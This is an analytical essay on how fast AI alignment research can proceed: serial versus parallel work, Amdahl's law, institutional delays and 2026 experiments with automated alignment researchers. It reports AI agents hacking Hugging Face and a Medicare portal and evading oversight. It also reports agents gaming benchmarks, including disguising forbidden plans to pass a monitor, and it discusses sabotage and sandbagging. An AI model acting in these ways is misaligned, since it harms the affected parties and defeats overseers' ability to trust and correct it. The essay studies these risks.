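Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divides alignment research into parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, in which each step needs the results of the one before. He expects a handful of years at best for serial work once an early form of human-level AI exists. One counterargument is that many more people will be working on the problem by then. Soares doubts this, and argues that even if they were, they could finish the parallel work without finishing the serial work.

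He illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose that making a human-level AI safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a chain. The project takes 25 years whether it employs 184 people or 10,000.

Now suppose that this AI is 26 years away, and that someone offers to complete all 900 years of parallel work in a way that brings the AI forward by two years. That would leave 24 years, one fewer than the chains need. Soares uses the example against researchers who justify making models more capable by saying that better models help alignment research. He says that his real view is more complicated than the toy model, and that even 25 years is optimistic.

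By his rule of thumb, work close to observing how models behave can be done in parallel, because thousands of people can observe at once, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is serial. He points to mathematics and physics, where researchers have often built on slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation, trained in those concepts, saw how to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts five years would be enough, however many people joined.

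One reader of his argument guessed that each doubling of the period between understanding roughly how human-level AI will work and reaching strong superintelligence improves humanity's prospects by 0.5% to 1%. On that view, going from three months to six helps as much as going from five years to ten. In the toy model, by contrast, extra months don't help until there are enough of them to finish the chains.

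### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares has also claimed that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". Stacking would mean that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to work together on one direction, but none saved much time.

One reader replied that this was to be expected, since a million people could not build a nuclear power station a thousand times as fast as a thousand people could. The same reader suspected that management had failed, because good researchers are not necessarily good at organising teams and even experienced managers often fail. If so, we can learn little about alignment research itself from a few failed attempts.

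Other readers objected that Soares takes his examples from theory, and that engineering work is easier to divide. They cited the rapid technical progress of wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Both could be right if the work is serial until someone finds the right approach and mostly parallel afterwards.

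Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which chains of serial work will matter. Those who study the inside of models found little they could interpret in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but much more in deep networks trained on photographs. Someone who had started a long chain of work on the small networks might have wasted years. Some serial work can begin only when a sufficiently capable model exists, so delaying that model to gain calendar time doesn't always help.

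A large workforce can still make many attempts at once. In a reply to *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger proposes a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% will succeed. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand are almost certain to have one.

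Adding more teams shortens the wait for somebody to have the right idea, but not the time it takes to develop it, which might still be ten years. A thousand copies of one AI would also not have fully independent chances of finding the idea, because they share the same blind spots.

### Two limits on speed

Amdahl's law, which critics of *AI 2027* apply to capability research, gives the speed-up of a whole project when only part of it gets faster:

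speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and s is its speedup factor. In the table, s is 1,000.

| Share of the work that gets 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole | Duration of a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 90% | 9.9 | 1 year |
| 99% | 91 | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 500 | 7 days |

In the second row, the tenth of the work that did not speed up takes nearly all of the remaining year. Speeding up the rest a millionfold would save only a few more days. A ten-year safety project can fit into a six-month interval only if the steps that do not speed up make up less than 5% of the original time.

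The law assumes that the list of steps stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that in capability research, better researchers might need fewer slow steps because they learn more from each. A safety team that designed its experiments well enough could perhaps likewise run one long experiment instead of five.

Diminishing returns also limit progress, but adding researchers still helps. If progress grows as the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), 10,000 times as many researchers make 100 times as much progress, and a company can always double its progress by quadrupling its researchers. But adding researchers does not shorten a step that takes a month regardless of how many people work on it.

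The two limits can apply to the same project. Suppose researchers can divide 99% of a ten-year project among themselves, and this part speeds up with the square root of their number, while the remaining 1% takes 37 days however many there are. With 10,000 times the original staff, the shared part takes 36 days and the whole project takes 73. Another hundredfold increase in staff cuts the shared part to less than four days, but the whole project still takes about 40.

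### AI researchers may think faster

The strongest reply to Soares is that AI researchers may think faster than humans as well as outnumber them. His chains of steps take 25 years at human speed, but a faster AI could complete the same steps in the same order much sooner.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* estimates how much faster AI could do alignment research than humans. It supposes that a language model writes about 50 tokens per second, and that replacing one second of a human researcher's work takes 100 tokens, written in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. Each stream takes a fifth of a second, so the AI works at five times human speed. On the post's assumptions about computing power, each month of the leading developer's initial lead corresponds to 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

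For research that must be done in sequence, completing 15 months of work per calendar month matters more than having 15,000 researchers. At that rate, a sequence that would take humans 25 years requires a lead of 20 months. At the 57 times human speed that *AI 2027* assumes for October 2027, it takes just over five months.

However, writing faster doesn't guarantee better thinking. If human scientists needed a new generation to abandon a bad framework, an AI trained on their papers might be stuck in the same framework and reach the same dead end 57 times as fast. A newly trained model might abandon it, in which case the change of generations would take months. Nobody has tested either possibility on a problem of this kind.

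The reply also applies only to steps that consist of thinking. Other steps depend on computers, people or events in the world, and a faster mind would spend a larger share of its time waiting for them.

### Experiments and evidence from use

There is a physical limit to how fast a training run can go. Each step adjusts the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Adding chips shortens each step, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange their results. Better hardware can raise the speed limit but not remove it.

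Some behaviour also appears only after a run has been going for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its agents left the first note for others during training on 12 May 2026. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, and on 26 June they obtained administrator access to the software service where they had been leaving their notes. Having more people study the first note on the day it appeared would not have let them observe what the agents did six weeks later.

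Developers have some choice about whether to run long experiments. Testing whether an AI's aims drift over a year of work with human colleagues takes a year, because the colleagues work at human speed. If the colleagues were simulated, the AI could get through the same number of tasks in days, but the developer would then have to decide whether to trust the simulation.

Evidence from real use depends on the number of uses as much as on time. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one in N uses, a developer needs about 3N uses without a failure. For a failure rate below one in ten million, that is about 30 million uses, which take a month at a million a day or three days at ten million a day. A wider release can therefore shorten the wait, but it also exposes more people if something goes wrong.

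Adding users does not speed up harm that develops slowly. If people gradually lose the ability to check an AI's work because they rely on it, a developer has to wait for this to happen before measuring it, which is a physical limit, or at least a human one. The calculation for rare failures also assumes that someone notices every failure, and in 2026 that proved wrong.

### How long people took in 2026

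On 18 June, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. (It dates the breach to 19 June, because it was already the early morning there.)

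OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email arrived.

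The attack on Hugging Face left a similar record. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July were unaware of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

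*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

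| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: from the first signs that one OpenAI team saw to tracing the attack | late May to 20 July | about 8 weeks |
| Hugging Face: from the start of the peak to tracing the attack | 11 to 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face: from OpenAI's public admission to the full reports | 21 July to 26 August | 36 days |
| Medicare: from the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 18 June to 12 August | up to 55 days |
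| Medicare: from that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Medicare: from the email to the prime minister's office | from 10 September | 9 days |

Hardly any of this time was physically necessary. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review earlier incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

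By then OpenAI had introduced real-time monitoring and new procedures. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that these allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Because changing its procedures cut the delay from about a month to two days, the earlier delay was largely the company's choice, or at least the result of its failure to make one.

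The government had its own delays. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's late notice but also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

About 12 weeks passed between the Medicare breach and the email. At a progress multiplier of 3, roughly the present figure for algorithmic research at Anthropic, a company makes as much progress in that time as humans alone would make in eight months. At a multiplier of 25, it makes almost six years of such progress, and at 250 it makes 57 years. If institutions stay as slow as they were in 2026, a warning could arrive long after the developer has replaced the system it concerns.

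### Human checking

AI can do part of the tracing and checking. Hugging Face used language models to pick out the suspicious signals that revealed an attack, then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct it (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). Leading commercial models refused some requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran the analysis with an open model on its own machines.

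A full explanation took longer. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on how the agents had behaved between 7 and 13 July. Reviewers had to do more than count events to understand why the agents had acted as they did.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human ability could matter once AI does most of the safety research. In the additive model, total progress is the sum of what people and AI contribute. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their ability multiplies its output. If AI contributes 1,000 units and people contribute 1, doubling the human contribution raises the total from 1,001 to 1,002 in the additive model and from 1,000 to 2,000 in the multiplicative model.

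If the multiplicative model is right, a developer with a million AI researchers may still learn slowly because few people can tell which of the AIs' results are sound. Training people to judge them takes years and has to happen before the interval starts. On a smaller scale, one reader reports finding language models useful only for questions they can almost answer already, because otherwise they can't spot the errors quickly.

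Another reader doubts that supervision will hold research back for long. The reader thinks developers' fear of using their most capable models without better oversight tools will constrain research more, so people should build those tools now. The post's author replies that nobody can measure the risk of using a model well enough to say when the tools are good enough, and that learning to measure it also requires basic research.

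A developer could let AI systems check each other and act on the result at once, without people in the process. But a flawed AI may miss or hide another's flaws, so the slowest part of human checking may also be the most dangerous to drop.

### Companies and law

How long a company takes to make decisions about its models is also a choice. Managers can cancel a training run in an afternoon. They take longer when they gather evidence, listen to objections or consult outsiders, and Amdahl's law applies to them as much as to researchers. If each decision takes two weeks and depends on the one before, a company can make at most 13 in six months, whatever its AI researchers achieve in between. The waiting period that Amodei proposes between models would be a deliberate delay.

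Passing laws takes even longer. The Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027, at least six months after the breach. Parliaments can pass emergency laws within days, so the delay isn't physically necessary, but the usual months of consultation and debate let the people affected object and help legislators find mistakes. If the interval lasted six months, a government would mostly have to rely on existing laws.

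Some laws can shorten other delays. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A two-day deadline would have forced the company to send its Medicare email almost a month earlier.

Competition can shorten delays that exist by choice, but not the minimum time a training run physically requires. A forecaster who adds up all the reviews, approvals and waiting periods of 2026 may therefore overestimate the interval's length. Companies in a race could drop many of these steps, which would shorten the interval by reducing how much people examine.

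### Decades of philosophy or ordinary science?

Some people think alignment would take decades even if every institution acted instantly. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* takes up Soares's distinction and asks whether the field needs 10 to 30 years of serial research. The essay uses “technical philosophy” to mean the ability to reason about abstract concepts with extreme precision.

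The author's argument is based on what a superintelligence would do with a loosely defined goal. Developers would have to specify a goal that still meant what they intended after the AI had revised its whole picture of the world, and that held up when the AI pursued it far harder than any person could. Philosophers have not settled much simpler questions, such as what counts as an object, so the author expects the work to be hard and sees no way to avoid it.

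The essay gives at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence is really hard. Its author considers estimates as low as 15% reasonable for the chance that alignment requires a pause of 10 to 30 years, and thinks even 15% makes it crazy for Anthropic to race. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that much depends on this number, but put it at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%. He said he might give a much higher probability to the milder claim that alignment takes some years of serial research with models stronger than today's.

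Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic and speaking for himself, accepts that present methods would fail with an unboundedly powerful AI. He asks whether moderately capable AI could help people align more capable AI in small steps, with an AI of IQ 150 helping to align one of 155, which helps with one of 160. They would only have to continue until AI could help stop anyone from recklessly building a superintelligence. People could then take as long as they liked over the philosophy. The decades of serial work might still be necessary, but would fall in the middle of the interval instead of before it.

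The essay also counts on help from such AI, but warns that this help may draw researchers towards the problems AI is good at. If AI makes experiments much easier but conceptual work no easier, a laboratory may run more experiments and put off the conceptual questions it must answer to know whether its methods will still work on a superintelligence.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, with hypotheses, experiments and results that others can check. People have a good record of judging such work, though it is harder to judge than a task with a single score. The essay says that some alignment research is conceptual, and that "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak way to evaluate it. But it also says that automated empirical research should help a great deal, partly by testing and improving the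 AI systems that would do the conceptual work.

The hopeful view already has some support for failures that a benchmark can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that AI agents reduced ten such failures. The dispute is mainly about failures that have no benchmark, and about whether people can't build one because the concepts are missing.

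An AI that could do the philosophy at 57 times human speed would complete 10 to 30 years of it in two to six months. Within those same months, people would have to judge arguments that would have taken them decades to work out themselves. If the AI could not do the philosophy, people would complete only six months of it in six months, however many experiments the AI ran.

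## What have experiments with automated alignment research shown?

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments on making AI behave as intended. During 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme gave such agents safety problems that a benchmark can score. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, presented an agent that retrains models to be less sycophantic and less politically biased. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader experiment on ten kinds of failure and compared the agents with human researchers. Their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much is learned about safety per hour of research effort when success is easy to measure.

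### How the agents worked

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
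| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. The work then went as follows:

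1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote up each known method as a recipe.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and the scores so far. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code. It rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it.
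5. The agent posted the result on a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped improving.

The agents could build training data from templates, public datasets and the small model's own answers. The best method against deception used pairs of prompts that differed in a single fact. One prompt might claim that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the other that it is Canberra. The model learned to correct the false claim and continue from the true one. Without the true claims, it might have learned to contradict people even when they were right.

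Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

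### Did the fixes hold up on other tests?

The researchers hid one further benchmark for each of the ten failures from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The size of the improvement varied widely. On the benchmarks the agents worked on, the best method closed more than 80% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy.

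To see whether the fixes did damage elsewhere, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. With a few hundred questions per test, this check misses most drops smaller than about 11 points. All ten winning models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In the title of the first version, Chen and colleagues claimed that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. In the revised title, they dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterized failures.

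Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing better audit results. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on the audit's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure and have not tested their explanations for the pattern. If the pattern is general, much of the later effort probably raised benchmark scores without making the models much safer.

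### From small models to real training

In the main experiment, a strong AI retrained much weaker ones. Developers who use each model to align the next need a weaker AI to train a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

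This is impressive for 60 hours, but it doesn't show that the agent did nearly all the work of alignment training, because the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. The agent was also optimising for the same audit that produced the final figure, and nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

An earlier experiment did less well when the researchers tried its results in real training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one, as people will have to do with AI smarter than themselves. It scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher and a strong student trained with perfect supervision. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of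 the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% within five days, taking 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another good one worked on mathematics but failed on code. After 800 hours of research had almost solved the benchmark, the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. In this one attempt, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, so the method may still turn out to be useful.

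### Agents and human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had published on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20%.

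The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents learned from the scores of earlier attempts. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

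With those reservations, the two experiments give a rough rate for converting agent time to human time. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for the whole team of five, the agents spent 32 agent-hours. People proposed about four ideas per failure at up to eight hours each, or about 34 hours in all. Counting only the winning idea would give eight hours. In the weak-to-strong experiment, two people worked for seven days, which is 14 person-days, or 2.8 ordinary working weeks.

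| Comparison | Human work | Agent work | Agent-hours per 40-hour human week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failures, all human ideas counted | about 34 hours | 32 hours | about 37 |
| Alignment failures, winning idea only | 8 hours | 32 hours | 160 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 14 days | 800 hours | at most about 290 |

The last figure is an upper limit because the agents far surpassed the human result in 800 hours, so they must have matched it sooner. On these estimates, an agent does research at about human speed or slower, partly because it has to wait for each training run. Its advantage is that it costs less than a person. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the graphics chips, while the people cost $150 an hour. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an agent-hour cost $22, including computing.

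The estimates differ by a factor of eight, and they leave out much of the human work. People chose the problems, built the monitors, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from having ideas and trying them out to designing good tests.

It is also unclear what human ideas add once the tests exist. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents did no better in 30 runs that each started from a human proposal than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different proposal did not help either, because the agents had converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. But all the agents had read the published literature, so even those that chose their own direction were drawing on human ideas. In the weak-to-strong experiment, giving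 each agent a different, deliberately vague direction made the search much faster.

### Why these tasks are the easy case

The agents in both experiments could see within hours whether an idea worked. That will be impossible for some dangerous failures, which appear only after an AI has been working for days. If each test took five days, five agents would need 150 days to try 150 methods. New kinds of failure also have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on past model generations to predict which failures the next generation will show, so that people can prepare tests in advance.

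Even with a benchmark, a high score can make a method look successful when it fails on other benchmarks. In one run on defending against prompt injection, the agents saw their scores on only one benchmark instead of several. They closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and minus 12% on two others.

A model can also score well by refusing more requests. In week-long runs on larger models, agents worked on all ten failures at once. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest score was 48, more than twice the score of the best method the researchers accepted, but the model with that score refused harmless requests too often. The researchers caught this because they had expected it and set up a separate check.

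In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the team closed one loophole, the agents found others. Chen and colleagues used stricter controls and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Their monitor detected no cheating behind the methods they report as best.

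Some of what the agents produced is useful beyond the models they repaired. In runs on sycophancy, agents that could use only ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data they used. When they could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, they closed 19%, and with no restrictions they closed 26%. This suggests that the training objective matters more than the data, and researchers can test that on the next model. There was only one run of each kind, on one small model, so the finding is not yet established.

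### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics chips. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

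The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and never returned to them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One author observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

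AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, and the agents' own review program never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would only have produced a longer paper with the same flaws. If so, doubling the research effort would have added little knowledge.

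The work had some value. The agent studying personas found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly. Its reviewers considered this finding potentially interesting. The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results in the final papers.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, though that agent used up its model budget in just over two days. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Pilot runs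 with less reasoning had gone worse, so stronger models may well do better.

### Which results can people check?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith orders tasks from those with a single score, through ordinary empirical science, to conceptual work. The tasks that Chen and colleagues set are at the easy end of this ordering.

His goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects this to be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and thinks it would greatly speed up the rest of the work. But people would have to trust its research. When they assess a colleague's work, they rely partly on knowing that the colleague was honestly trying. They have much weaker grounds for assuming this of an AI, so they need better ways to check the work itself.

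The problem gets worse if the AI has aims of its own. It could sabotage the research or sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). A benchmark protects only partly against either. A sandbagging agent's score doesn't show how much better it could have done, and a saboteur can introduce a flaw that the benchmark doesn't test, leaving the score intact. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, so the low rate of cheating is weak evidence about agents that would.

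Carlsmith still proposes automating the empirical work first, and using that work to test ways of overseeing AI and catching it scheming before trusting AI with conceptual work. He warns that even this might fail for lack of time, computing power or money.

The experiments support parts of this plan. Agents can already do useful work on measurable targets. They did poorly on the two empirical questions without a score, but the human graders easily recognised this. That fits Carlsmith's view that people are fairly good at judging ordinary science. It is less clear that the graders would recognise a subtle error in a much better paper. None of the experiments tested conceptual work.

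### When more research effort means more learning

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a plan to automate alignment research can fail. The AI may sabotage the research. People and AI may fail to find a solution, in which case they at least know they have failed. Or the research may look convincing but contain a serious error that nobody notices, so developers build the next model in the false belief that it is safe. This third failure can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, because some alignment research is hard to supervise.

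A simple calculation shows how much depends on the check. Let q be the share of results that are right, and c the share of wrong results that a check catches. If the check passes everything that is right, the share of accepted results that are right is

q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × (1 − c))

Suppose that agents produce 10,000 results and half are correct. A check that catches 95% of the errors lets through all 5,000 correct results and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted results are correct. If the check catches only 20% of the errors, it lets through 4,000 wrong results, and only 56% of the accepted results are correct. Ten times as much research effort produces ten times as many correct and wrong results, which leaves these percentages unchanged.

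The difference grows when one conclusion depends on several others. Suppose the case that a model is safe rests on five accepted results whose errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is 78% under the good check and 5% under the poor one. Errors from a blind spot shared by all the agents are not independent, so they may be rarer in total and still invalidate every argument about the same subject.

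Research effort is therefore a reasonable measure of safety learning for failures like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, if people test the results on something the agents have not optimised for. Even for these failures, the audits suggest that later hours of research may yield less than earlier ones. On open-ended questions, current agents can spend thousands of dollars and days of work without adding much to what people know. In conceptual work, many AI researcher-years could produce mostly arguments that nobody can judge. A company that claims 100,000 researcher-years of safety research would tell outsiders more by reporting how many of the results had passed an independent test.

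## How much is learned when safety and capability research speed up at different rates?

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's median figures, a company makes as much capability progress in the ten months from superhuman coder to superintelligence as humans alone would make in 118 years. How much it learns about safety in those months depends on how much AI speeds up safety research. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the company also does 118 years of safety research at the pace of a human team. If AI never makes safety research more than five times as fast, the company does at most about four years of it.

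### From two multipliers to an amount of learning

Let h be the safety progress that a human team without AI help makes in a year. Let m_s be the factor by which AI speeds up safety research, and m_c the factor for capability research. In a short stretch of calendar time dt, the company gains

safety progress = h × m_s × dt

capability progress = m_c × dt

where capability progress is in human-only years. By the second line, a small piece of capability progress dp takes a time dt = dp ÷ m_c. Putting this into the first line and adding up the pieces over an interval of C human-only years gives

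learning = ∫₀^C h × (m_s ÷ m_c) dp

Calendar time no longer appears, and only the ratio of the two multipliers matters. If they are always equal, the amount learned is h × C, whether the company crosses the interval in ten months or ten years.

The table applies the formula to the 118-year interval. It uses the capability multipliers from the earlier calculation, which rise from 5 to 2,000 and give a crossing time of about 0.85 calendar years.

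| Safety multiplier | Learning over the interval |
|---|---|
| Equal to the capability multiplier | 118h |
| Half the capability multiplier | 59h |
| Equal until it reaches 25, then constant | about 15h |
| Square root of the capability multiplier | about 7h |
| Constant at 5 | about 4.3h |

A company can learn little even if its safety multiplier keeps rising. When the safety multiplier is the square root of the capability multiplier, it rises from about 2 to 45, which would be a very large speed-up by today's standards, but the company learns only 7h because capability research speeds up much more.

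With a constant multiplier of 5, the formula reduces to 5 × h × 0.85, so learning is proportional to calendar time. The company gains about 2h of learning before it has a superhuman AI researcher. It gains only 0.8h during the last 95 human-only years of capability progress, which take two months.

Suppose every capability multiplier is half as large, so that the crossing takes twenty months. If the safety multiplier stays at 5, learning doubles to about 8.5h. If safety research also slows by half, learning stays at 118h. A slowdown that takes the same proportion of chips and AI labour from both kinds of research therefore lengthens the crossing without increasing learning. This is why the exemption for safety work in Amodei's proposed waiting period matters.

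Nobody has measured the safety multiplier. It is probably much higher for failures that a benchmark can score than for open-ended questions. Steps that take a fixed amount of calendar time also limit it.

### The share of compute that goes to safety

The formula takes h and the multipliers as fixed, but a company can change them by reallocating its compute. Suppose it uses 5% of its compute for safety research, 50% for capability research and the rest for serving customers, and that the speed of each kind of research is proportional to the square root of its compute. If the company raises the safety share to 25% by taking compute away from serving customers, safety research becomes √5 (about 2.2) times as fast. If the two multipliers were equal before, learning over the interval rises from 118h to 264h. If the compute comes from capability research instead, that research also slows by about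 23%, and learning rises to about 340h.

Safety research appears to receive a small share of AI companies' research resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

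A legal minimum for safety research would force regulators to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding this question by requiring publication. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, 25% in its example, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. However, companies may keep their best algorithms out of work they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their real models.

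### Old knowledge and growing needs

The integral also treats everything researchers learn as equally useful at the end. Suppose instead that only half of what they know remains useful each time the company reaches Kokotajlo and Lifland's next milestone. With a constant safety multiplier of 5, useful knowledge at the end falls from 4.3h to about 2h. If safety and capability research have equal multipliers, it falls only from 118h to about 106h, because researchers then learn most of what they know in the last two months, on systems close to the final one.

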